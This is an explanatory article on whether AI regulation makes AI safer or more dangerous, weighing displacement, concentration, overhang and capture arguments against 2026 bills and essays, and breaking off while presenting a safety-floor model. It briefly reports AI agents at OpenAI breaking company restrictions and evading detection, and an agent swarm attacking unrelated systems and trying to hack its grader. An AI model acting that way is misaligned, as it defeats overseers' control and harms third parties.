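# Does Regulating AI Make It Safer or More Dangerous? The Regulation-Backfire Argument and Its Evidence

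## The claim that regulation makes AI more dangerous

The regulation-backfire argument holds that government rules on artificial intelligence can leave the public less safe than having no rules. Most disputes over AI law are about how much safety a rule adds and what burdens it imposes. Critics who make the backfire argument say a rule can also make AI more dangerous by pushing development abroad or out of sight, leaving it in the hands of a few companies, restraining only the developers who were already careful, or letting firms leave safety work to others.

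Matthew Petti (2026) makes a recent version of this claim in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, an essay for the American libertarian magazine Reason. Petti criticizes the campaign to stop uncontrolled work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across most mental tasks. Petti argues that the campaigners would keep the technology with "an unaccountable monopoly", and that under a ban ordinary people would know less about how far AI had advanced and have fewer means of protecting themselves when others misused it.

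### What counts as backfire

Regulation means binding government rules on developing, selling or using AI, from a duty to publish safety plans to a ban. Voluntary pledges don't count, even if a government organizes them. Harm means the expected damage worldwide from AI accidents, misuse or loss of human control, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A rule backfires when total harm is higher with the rule than it would have been without it.

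Total danger matters because a rule can make one country's AI industry safer and still backfire if the work it drives out does more damage elsewhere. The comparison with a world without the rule matters just as much, because AI models grow more capable by the month and danger may rise after a law passes for reasons unrelated to the law.

AI activity can go unseen without the rule too, so the argument that rules would drive AI out of sight has to start from how much is visible now. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites an episode that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained internet access on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this activity.

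Many objections to AI regulation are weaker than the claim that it makes AI more dangerous, but are easily confused with it. The most familiar is that rules have too many drawbacks, such as stifling innovation. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) attributes this worry to critics of the companies' own calls for safeguards. Another objection is that a rule would achieve nothing. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made both objections in a television interview on 6 December 2026. *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports his warning that a law to slow AI would deprive Britain of access to the most advanced models and damage its economy, and that no country could pass such a law alone and expect it to constrain the global race. If Reynolds is right, the law would not be worth passing, but it would make AI more dangerous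 only if losing those models or slowing British firms raised the risk to somebody.

The complaint that regulation does nothing can also be about how a rule is drafted. Several American proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement. Lorica doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular.

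### Four ways a rule could raise the danger

Critics of bans most readily cite displacement, in which activity moves to a place, firm or product that the rule does not cover. Displacement leads to underground development when neither regulators nor the public can see the work. According to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence expect a ban to push research underground or towards less trustworthy states.

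Compliance costs or scarce licences could keep small competitors out, concentrating development of the most capable AI in fewer organisations. This would be dangerous because the remaining developers would have more power and fewer outsiders would be able to check their work.

A rule may also restrain only careful developers. When firms that respect the law slow down, reckless firms that ignore it gain ground, even if no one relocates or hides their work. The argument is at least a decade old. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, credits Kaushal and Nolan (2015) with the observation that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it.

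Finally, a rule can lead a firm to leave safety work to others. If the law sets a safety floor (a minimum level of safety for a product or firm), a developer may do only the minimum and rely on its customers, an auditor or the regulator for the rest. Total safety effort could then fall even though everyone complies.

### How much displacement it takes

A small calculation can help show when displacement makes a rule harmful. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of real AI development.

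Set the total risk before the rule at 1, spread evenly over all activity. The rule displaces a share *q* of the activity, which becomes *k* times as risky as it was. The rest, 1 − *q*, stays within the rule's reach, and its risk falls by a fraction *r*. Total risk afterwards is

*qk* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

For *k* above 1, this exceeds the original 1 when

*q* > *r* / (*k* − 1 + *r*).

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the share of activity that must leave before the rule does more harm than good. Suppose the rule cuts the risk of the activity that stays by 30 percent. If the activity that leaves becomes twice as risky, the break-even share is 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. If it becomes ten times as risky, the share drops to 0.3/9.3, or about 3 percent.

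| Cut in risk for activity that stays (*r*) | Displaced work 1.2 times as risky | 2 times | 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 23% | 3% |
| 60% | 75% | 38% | 6% |
| 100% | 83% | 50% | 10% |

The bottom row describes a ban that everyone outside the displaced share obeys. In theory, such a ban can displace more activity than a mild rule and still reduce overall risk, because it removes so much risk from the activity it covers. But a ban also gives developers the strongest reason to leave or hide, so there is little reason to expect the same *q* and *k* in every row. The top row shows how the "does nothing" complaint weakens the case for a rule, since a rule that barely reduces risk at the firms it covers has almost no benefit to offset even slight displacement.

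Displaced work may not become riskier, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Developers who move beyond a law's reach may lose their staff, investors and best chips, and a careless project that cannot build a powerful model may be less dangerous than a careful one that can. If *k* is 1 or lower, displacement cannot raise total risk in this model, even if all activity moves.

The same point applies to the best-known worry in American politics. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) relays a report that many in the Trump administration fear a pause (a temporary halt to development) would aid China. Chinese gains might be bad for the United States for many reasons, but they make AI more dangerous only to the extent that AI work in China is riskier than the American work it replaces. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for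 rules on AI* describes an extensive framework of AI rules already in place in China.

The other mechanisms fit the formula less well. When a rule restrains only careful developers, *q* is the share of activity that passes to careless ones and *k* is how much riskier they are. Concentration and the passing-on of safety work change *r* instead. If they make it negative, activity under the rule becomes more dangerous, and the rule backfires even without displacement. The formula also assumes that the total amount of AI development stays fixed, but some developers would stop, and each one that does raises the break-even share.

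### The rules at issue in December 2026

How much activity moves to avoid a rule, and how much safer the remaining activity becomes, depends on the kind of rule. Disclosure rules require the least of developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers (those that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It sets a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, at 10²⁶ operations.

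Safety floors are the core of the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024 as the first comprehensive AI law. Providers of systems classed as high-risk must meet requirements on such things as accuracy and human oversight. The EU is phasing in these requirements over several years. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) lists the Act's enforcers as the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities in each member state.

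Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad, especially advanced AI chips, which the United States has controlled since 2022. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would add oversight of exports to what its title calls high-risk actors. It went to the Senate banking committee on 30 April. Unlike the other rules, these controls affect developers outside the country, so they could lower the risk from AI work that moves abroad.

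Licensing requires government approval before a model is released, while a ban forbids the work altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, includes both. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’*).

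*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

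The bill covers more than its name suggests. Del Schlangen (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, also for Reason, found that it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, so on their own description the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use.

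Some of the bill's clauses bear directly on displacement. Its prohibition covers deployment inside a company as well as release to the public, and it would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. These clauses might not work, but critics of the bill have to take them into account.

People can oppose this bill and still support other AI regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects a permanent ban by one country, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he calls for a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary.

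The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers from January. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

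By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, by the count of Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They pull in different directions:

- Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI.
- Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes protective legislation.
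- A House draft from a Republican and a Democrat, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override state AI laws for three years.

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for federal review of frontier systems. The government had still not published it by 9 September, when a group of advocates asked for its release in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page setting out four layers of checks for companies to adopt, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, with a vague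 reference to future laws. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord's results cannot show whether regulation backfires or works, because the accord is part of the voluntary system that a binding rule would replace.

### Perverse effects before AI

Critics argued that other laws would backfire long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of opposition to democratic and social reform, the economist Albert Hirschman called this argument the "perversity thesis", which holds that a reform worsens the problem it was meant to fix. He distinguished it from the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Objections to AI regulation fall into roughly the same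 three groups.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but objected that opponents of reform assumed them too readily, when often some of the intended benefit survives. In the terms of the calculation above, displacement happens in those cases but stays below the break-even share. Hirschman also saw that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, since a measure must change behavior substantially to produce the opposite of its aim and hardly at all to be futile. The warning that a superintelligence ban would be unenforceable and would also drive research underground has this problem, because researchers don't need to hide from a ban that nobody enforces. Research would go underground only if enforcement were strong enough to make open work unattractive but too weak to find the work that continues in secret.

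The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more sympathetic to perversity claims in "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State" (1990), an article about American regulation that defeats its own purpose. One paradox is that strict rules for new risks can increase total risk. Tight emission standards make new cars and power plants more expensive, so owners keep the old, dirtier ones running longer. Strict rules for new AI models might similarly keep people on older open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Another paradox is that overregulation produces underregulation. When a statute demands extremely strict limits for every substance an agency lists as toxic, the agency lists very few. Sunstein traced such results to particular design faults and argued for correcting them, for example by letting regulators weigh costs and by addressing old risks as well as new ones.

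## The arguments for and against, before any data

In 2023, thousands of people, including many AI scientists, signed an open letter asking companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Many of today's arguments took shape in the debate that followed. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed one round of that debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether governments could carry one out, and whether it would make matters worse.

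An objection to one type of pause may not apply to the others. The letter asked for a simple pause, in which everyone stops for a fixed period, in this case six months. Alexander found nobody in the debate willing to defend this type, although many had signed the letter. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous and end by the time rivals could catch up with the leading developers. A regulatory pause would last until a government agency could screen new frontier models, while a total stop would ban the work outright.

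### A jump in capability after the pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that any realistic pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. One reason she gave was that chip makers could keep improving their chips during a ban on training larger models. When the ban ended, developers could use years of improvements at once, and AI capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. This stored-up potential is usually called a compute overhang.

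The leap matters because developers make AI safer by building a system, finding out how it misbehaves and fixing the fault before they build a stronger one. A sudden advance removes the intermediate systems they would have learned from. Better chips alone would only bring AI back towards the capability it would have reached without a pause, so the extra danger has to come from the speed of the catch-up.

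The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a ten-year pause stores up a 16-fold gain, while a six-month pause stores up only about 15 percent. Stockpiled chips would add to both figures. Governments could lift a long pause gradually, but Belrose expected countries outside it to catch up and create pressure to end it quickly.

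The overhang argument assumes that hardware keeps improving at nearly its old pace while the biggest training runs are illegal. Progress might slow, because AI developers are among the chip makers' most important customers. A pause that also stopped data-centre construction, as Sanders's moratorium bill would, should leave a smaller overhang in the country that adopts it. To test the argument, one would measure chip investment under a binding limit on training and how abruptly capabilities rose after the limit ended.

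### Alignment research without new models

Belrose also expected a pause to stall alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no more powerful than the ones they already had. As a precedent, Belrose cited the years before 2020, when the field had no capable general models to study and turned to theory. Belrose thought much of that theory, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, led to dead ends. Daniel Filan disagreed, replying that parts of the book had held up and that it had even anticipated roughly where alignment research has since gone.

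Belrose's point matters only if researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing models. In 2023, Alexander asked a few alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. This is weak evidence, and Alexander wanted a broader survey.

The answer may also have changed since 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, Belrose's objection was sound at the time but no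 longer holds.

Another argument for going slower is simple arithmetic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that a race doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with each model before its successor arrives, so they have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This holds unless safety research speeds up equally, which it might, because more capable models can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list that possibility among the arguments for racing.

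*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, scorns the idea that slower work would be more careful work and complains that campaigners can almost never name a reason why it would be. More time with each model is one such reason, but it only gives companies the opportunity to be careful, and they could spend the extra months on new products. It would help to know how much staff time and computing power companies give to safety when a release is delayed.

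Extra research also helps little if a developer can't or won't hold back a model that fails its tests. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he treats it as a separate requirement for safe development, alongside progress in safety research and the evaluation of risk.

### Who gains when careful developers stop

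Belrose made the displacement argument with specific predictions. Illegal labs would operate inside the pausing countries by renting computers abroad. The researchers least concerned with safety would join companies elsewhere, perhaps working remotely, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Belrose assumed that these developers would be less careful than the ones they replaced, which puts *k* in the break-even calculation above 1.

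Some people who worry about displacement don't share that assumption. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Belrose's essay, told Alexander that the main problem with China catching up was that it would make cooperation harder, not that Chinese labs were less safe. He argued that leading labs need to cooperate near the end of the race, and that they will find this easier if there are few of them, all in the West. On this view, displacement can raise total risk even when everyone is as careful as before.

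The surgical pause is meant to address both worries. Suppose Western developers are about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. A pause of just under two years would gain the most time without giving up the lead. But developers might not know that danger was near or how long their lead was. The gap between leading and following developers can be measured, at least roughly, and so can the speed at which it closes when a leader pauses.

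"China will never agree" is a common objection to an international pause. Alexander replied that governments could start negotiating a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. That condition would protect a country from pausing alone, though it wouldn't ensure that signatories comply.

Defenders of regulation also argue that removing it would be dangerous. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping oversight in order to dominate AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". If two countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, both face the resulting danger.

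Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They point out that solving alignment would remove only one of several routes to catastrophe. Somebody could misuse a perfectly obedient system, or a country could start a war to stop a rival from building AGI. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and political agreements, which faster AI progress does little to speed up. A race also encourages secrecy, since companies don't want competitors to copy their ideas. Hidden development can therefore result from a lack of rules as well as from strict ones.

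Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs for two rivals. Each gets 3 if neither races, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 1, reduced from the 2 that advocates of racing might assign, to reflect the danger. Racing is still the better choice in this table whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The case against racing therefore depends on changing what the rival does, through cooperation or deterrence. Governments and companies could find out whether rivals slow down when a leader does.

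### Licences and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had a different danger in mind. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for developing frontier models. His argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
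2. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model private and let the public reach it through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. People with full access to the model then have far more power than everyone else, and they can use it to build better models.
4. A licensing law makes their lead harder to close, because a newcomer needs permission before building anything as good as the current best.

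Howard expected people to fight over this power. He thought some would steal the models and others would seek influence over the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world. He considered the board highly vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

He would regulate the use of AI instead, with liability for harm, special rules for high-risk applications and a duty to disclose when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. This alternative relies on his claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Events in 2026 have made that claim hard to defend. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing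 of the Frontier* (2026), notes that this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing is a kind of use, but rules that apply only when a product reaches customers would not yet have been in force.

The fourth step has a weakness too. Howard himself lists forces that concentrate AI without any licensing law, such as large companies' stores of data and their own chips. Quintin Pope, another participant in the pause debate, also argued that AI centralises power by default, and he supported rules that would help small labs catch up with big ones. So a defender of this step must show that licensing leaves fewer leading developers than there would otherwise have been, and that losing the others makes AI more dangerous. Counting how many new developers reach the frontier before and after a licensing law would help test the first claim.

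*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, presents similar fears as short stories. In one, a law requires a licence for any model above a compute threshold. Useful open-weight models disappear, everyone has to buy from the big AI companies, and the three largest end up producing more than half of everything made in the United States. In another, a regulator keeps approving huge computing requests from defence contractors, because they know the officials and the forms suit their kind of request, but refuses a small lab that wants to do harmless safety research.

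In a third story, by contrast, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a hit film about AI killing everyone. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and within four years AI development is back where it was, but spread across more countries and under governments less concerned with safety.

The post's author deliberately made some of the stories mutually exclusive. In one, a rule leaves AI to three giant companies, which everybody can see but which have too much power. In another, a rule scatters research among hidden labs that nobody can inspect. The number of frontier developers would fall in the first case and rise in the second. The remedies also conflict, because exempting small developers eases concentration but leaves more work unsupervised.

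One law could produce both failures in different parts of the industry. Legal work could concentrate in a few companies while people who steal models or ignore the law carry on elsewhere. Howard predicted something close to this. But the more easily outsiders can steal and copy models, the weaker the companies' monopoly becomes. A critic who expects both outcomes needs to estimate each separately, because evidence that a law has concentrated the industry doesn't show that it has driven work underground.

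### What governments would do with the power

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who writes about economics and technology, asked in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* why anyone would expect governments to use their power over AI to make it safer. He accepts that competition may push AI companies to move too fast, but argues that governments tend to be short-sighted, to compete for military advantage and to favour small, well-organised groups. As a small example of governments losing focus, he cites Senator Marsha Blackburn, who used a discussion of AI to ask about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

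Tabarrok added in the comments that companies can plan further ahead than politicians. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to protect. The argument applies to damage that reduces the company's own value but not to harm to strangers, and even a worldwide catastrophe can cost shareholders no more than their company is worth.

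The LessWrong post gives an example of how bad rules could misdirect safety work even at a company that obeys them. A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because an outdated regulation bars the company from releasing it until that is fixed. Records of how safety teams spend their hours before and after a law takes effect would show whether this happens on any scale.

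Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that people who want regulation to prevent extinction already know it often misfires, but believe the world is in even greater danger without it. He compared their position to operating on a patient who will probably die without treatment. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that the drastic rules some people want might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse at alignment than companies.

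Ngo observed that people who put the risk of doom at 10 percent may no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80 percent. Suppose, for example, that a drastic rule halves the risk from AI but adds ten percentage points of risk from tyranny. Someone who starts at 80 percent expects total risk to fall to about 50 percent, while someone who starts at 10 percent expects it to rise to about 15 percent. The two can therefore disagree about whether the rule backfires even if they agree on its effects.

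Kokotajlo favored only some kinds of regulation. He proposed that companies publicly report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. He also saw some appeal in a plain pause, since a simple rule is harder for industry to capture than a complicated one. Tabarrok answered that even a well-chosen demand can go wrong. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for in the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law on environmental review, and others have since used those powers for different purposes.

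These dangers are greatest with licences and bans, which give officials the most power and developers the most reason to leave. The case for weak rules is that they avoid most of these dangers and can still do more good than their direct effect suggests. Incident reports and whistleblower protection reveal warning signs, and a government also learns from the reports who is building what, which it would need to know to enforce stricter rules. Winter and Bullock (2026) build a strategy on this idea in *Radical Optionality*. They would avoid overregulation in the short term while increasing the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

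Weak rules can also backfire. A company that has to follow its published safety plan may publish a vaguer one, and politicians may decide that they have already dealt with AI. Researchers could check for the first problem by comparing plans published before and after a disclosure law. The second is harder to judge, because some weak laws in the past led to stronger ones and others did not.

### Public knowledge and public defences

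In an essay in Reason, Petti warns that a ban would deprive the public of both knowledge and defences. Petti also fears concentrated political power and expects the enforcement to be tyrannical. As evidence of what campaigners want, Petti cites *AI 2027*, a pair of future scenarios by writers on AI safety. Even in the happier scenario, the American government puts all AI labs under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government.

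The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence for everyone instead of reserving it for a chosen few, although its approval system for lesser models could still favour large companies. Rules such as Kokotajlo's reporting duty would increase public knowledge. Petti's point is strongest against a ban that stops open research without requiring any disclosure. One could compare what outsiders learn from legally required reports with what companies tell them voluntarily.

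The argument about defence has a similar limit. Petti and Howard both want the public to have powerful AI so that people can protect themselves, and Howard thought people would be safer if the world's best security researchers could all work with the most capable models. This holds only if wide access helps defenders more than attackers. That may vary by field, since a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer. After the release of a capable open-weight model, researchers could measure whether defenders repair flaws faster than criminals exploit them. A ban that everyone obeyed would keep the same tools from attackers, so the public's need for defences depends on how far attackers can get around the ban.

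Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence soon rather than wait for another "warning shot", an incident that reveals the danger before a worse one happens. Acting early has a practical advantage, because a model that hasn't been built can't be stolen or copied.

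The urgency also comes from distrust of the companies' own precautions. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. If companies abandon their precautions as the danger grows, a world without regulation is worse than critics of regulation suppose. That makes any given rule less likely to backfire, but it doesn't show that a ban would hold.

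### The pause that politics would produce

Campaigners may not get the pause they designed. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made this argument in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a moratorium on data centres. He tells people who care mainly about catastrophic risk to oppose a pause for this reason.

Leicht thinks a pause would put at risk a course of AI development that has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge data centres, so governments can see who the main developers are, and there is hardly any compute overhang (spare computing power that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities). Several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

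He also expects the pause movement to fail in Congress, because it unites the populist left and right without winning over the moderates who decide most votes. To succeed, it would need the support of people whose main concerns are jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. They outnumber the people worried about extinction, and they have little reason to insist on the details that would make a pause safe. Leicht imagines Congress passing a pause without the ban on chip exports, or restricting the release of models while leaving companies free to develop them internally.

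The most important thing missing would be a treaty. Negotiating one would take far longer than passing an American law, and politicians facing an election would choose the quicker victory. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, where American voters would have no control over them. Leicht thinks a single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development.

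That last claim is in tension with his praise for the supply chain. If democracies control most of what it takes to build advanced AI, they can withhold it from a country that holds out, at least for a while. Leicht answers that supply chains move and that existing chips could accumulate elsewhere. The disagreement is then about whether another country could build up the necessary computing power before negotiators could agree on a treaty.

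The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, is more confident that one government can make a useful start. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. More elaborate measures would follow. Leicht doubts whether Congress would keep such provisions, and Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement offers an early test. Leicht's prediction will look right if the bill loses the export controls and international clauses of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before a vote.

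Supporters of a pause sometimes say that even a doomed bill helps by making milder proposals look reasonable. Leicht replies that the moratorium bill has no milder version to help. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the moratorium instead of proposing something gentler. Leicht had already warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular campaigning would change the policy debate for the worse.

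He still supports regulation. He would begin with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a closely supervised market for independent auditors, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find.

### Whom pacing protects

The capture argument came up again in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His plan for "pacing the frontier" starts by giving outside evaluators the same sort of access to AI companies that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

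David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports his remarks and tries to support them. Erick Erickson published the column under his own name but says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of it. The column's best point is that an audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does. Amodei's essay asks for audits and, according to the column, doesn't mention product liability.

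A hypothetical $10 million audit would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $100 million and 0.1% from one that earns $10 billion. But a compute threshold would exempt most small companies, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. Developers that release open-weight models near the frontier may have the most to fear. The column names Meta as the most exposed.

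Some people who don't oppose regulation also suspect Amodei's motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race to build bigger models may simply be a poor sales pitch. After Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) again asked who would benefit most.

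Rules that favour Anthropic could still make AI safer. To prove backfire, the critic has to show not only that Anthropic would profit, but also that the rules would either shut out developers who would have made AI safer or replace real oversight with the appearance of it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf mainly criticizes the proposal for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He argues that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn the same as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators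 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Sacks and Karpf both fear capture, but Karpf wants tougher state enforcement. He criticizes oversight that companies design for themselves, so his argument supports binding rules more than it undermines them. Once the evaluators start work, outsiders could test his predictions by tracking how many evaluators later work for the companies they evaluated and whether their findings ever delay a release.

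## Models of safety standards that lower safety

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. People still argue about where rules should apply. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that nobody should expect frontier developers to manage these risks alone.

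If rules cover only the companies that apply AI, however, their products can end up less safe than they would be with no rules. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, reached this conclusion with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in July 2026. Press coverage such as Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, made the finding sound broader than it is. The model shows that some weak rules backfire under precisely defined conditions.

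### A developer, a specialist and a floor

One firm, the developer, trains a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its safety. A second firm, the specialist, then adapts the model to a particular use and can make it safer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer handles training and general safeguards, while the specialist does the clinical testing and monitors errors.

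A safer product earns more, and the two firms split the revenue. Before either firm invests, a regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both. Neither firm can go below its floor, but either can withdraw, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing.

The full model also includes performance, but the mechanism is easier to see when safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Let *x* be the safety of the developer's model and *y* the safety of the finished product. The profits are:

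- developer: *δRy* − *c*₀*x*²
- specialist: (1 − *δ*)*Ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)²

Here *R* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work at each firm. A firm's costs grow with the square of its safety work, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

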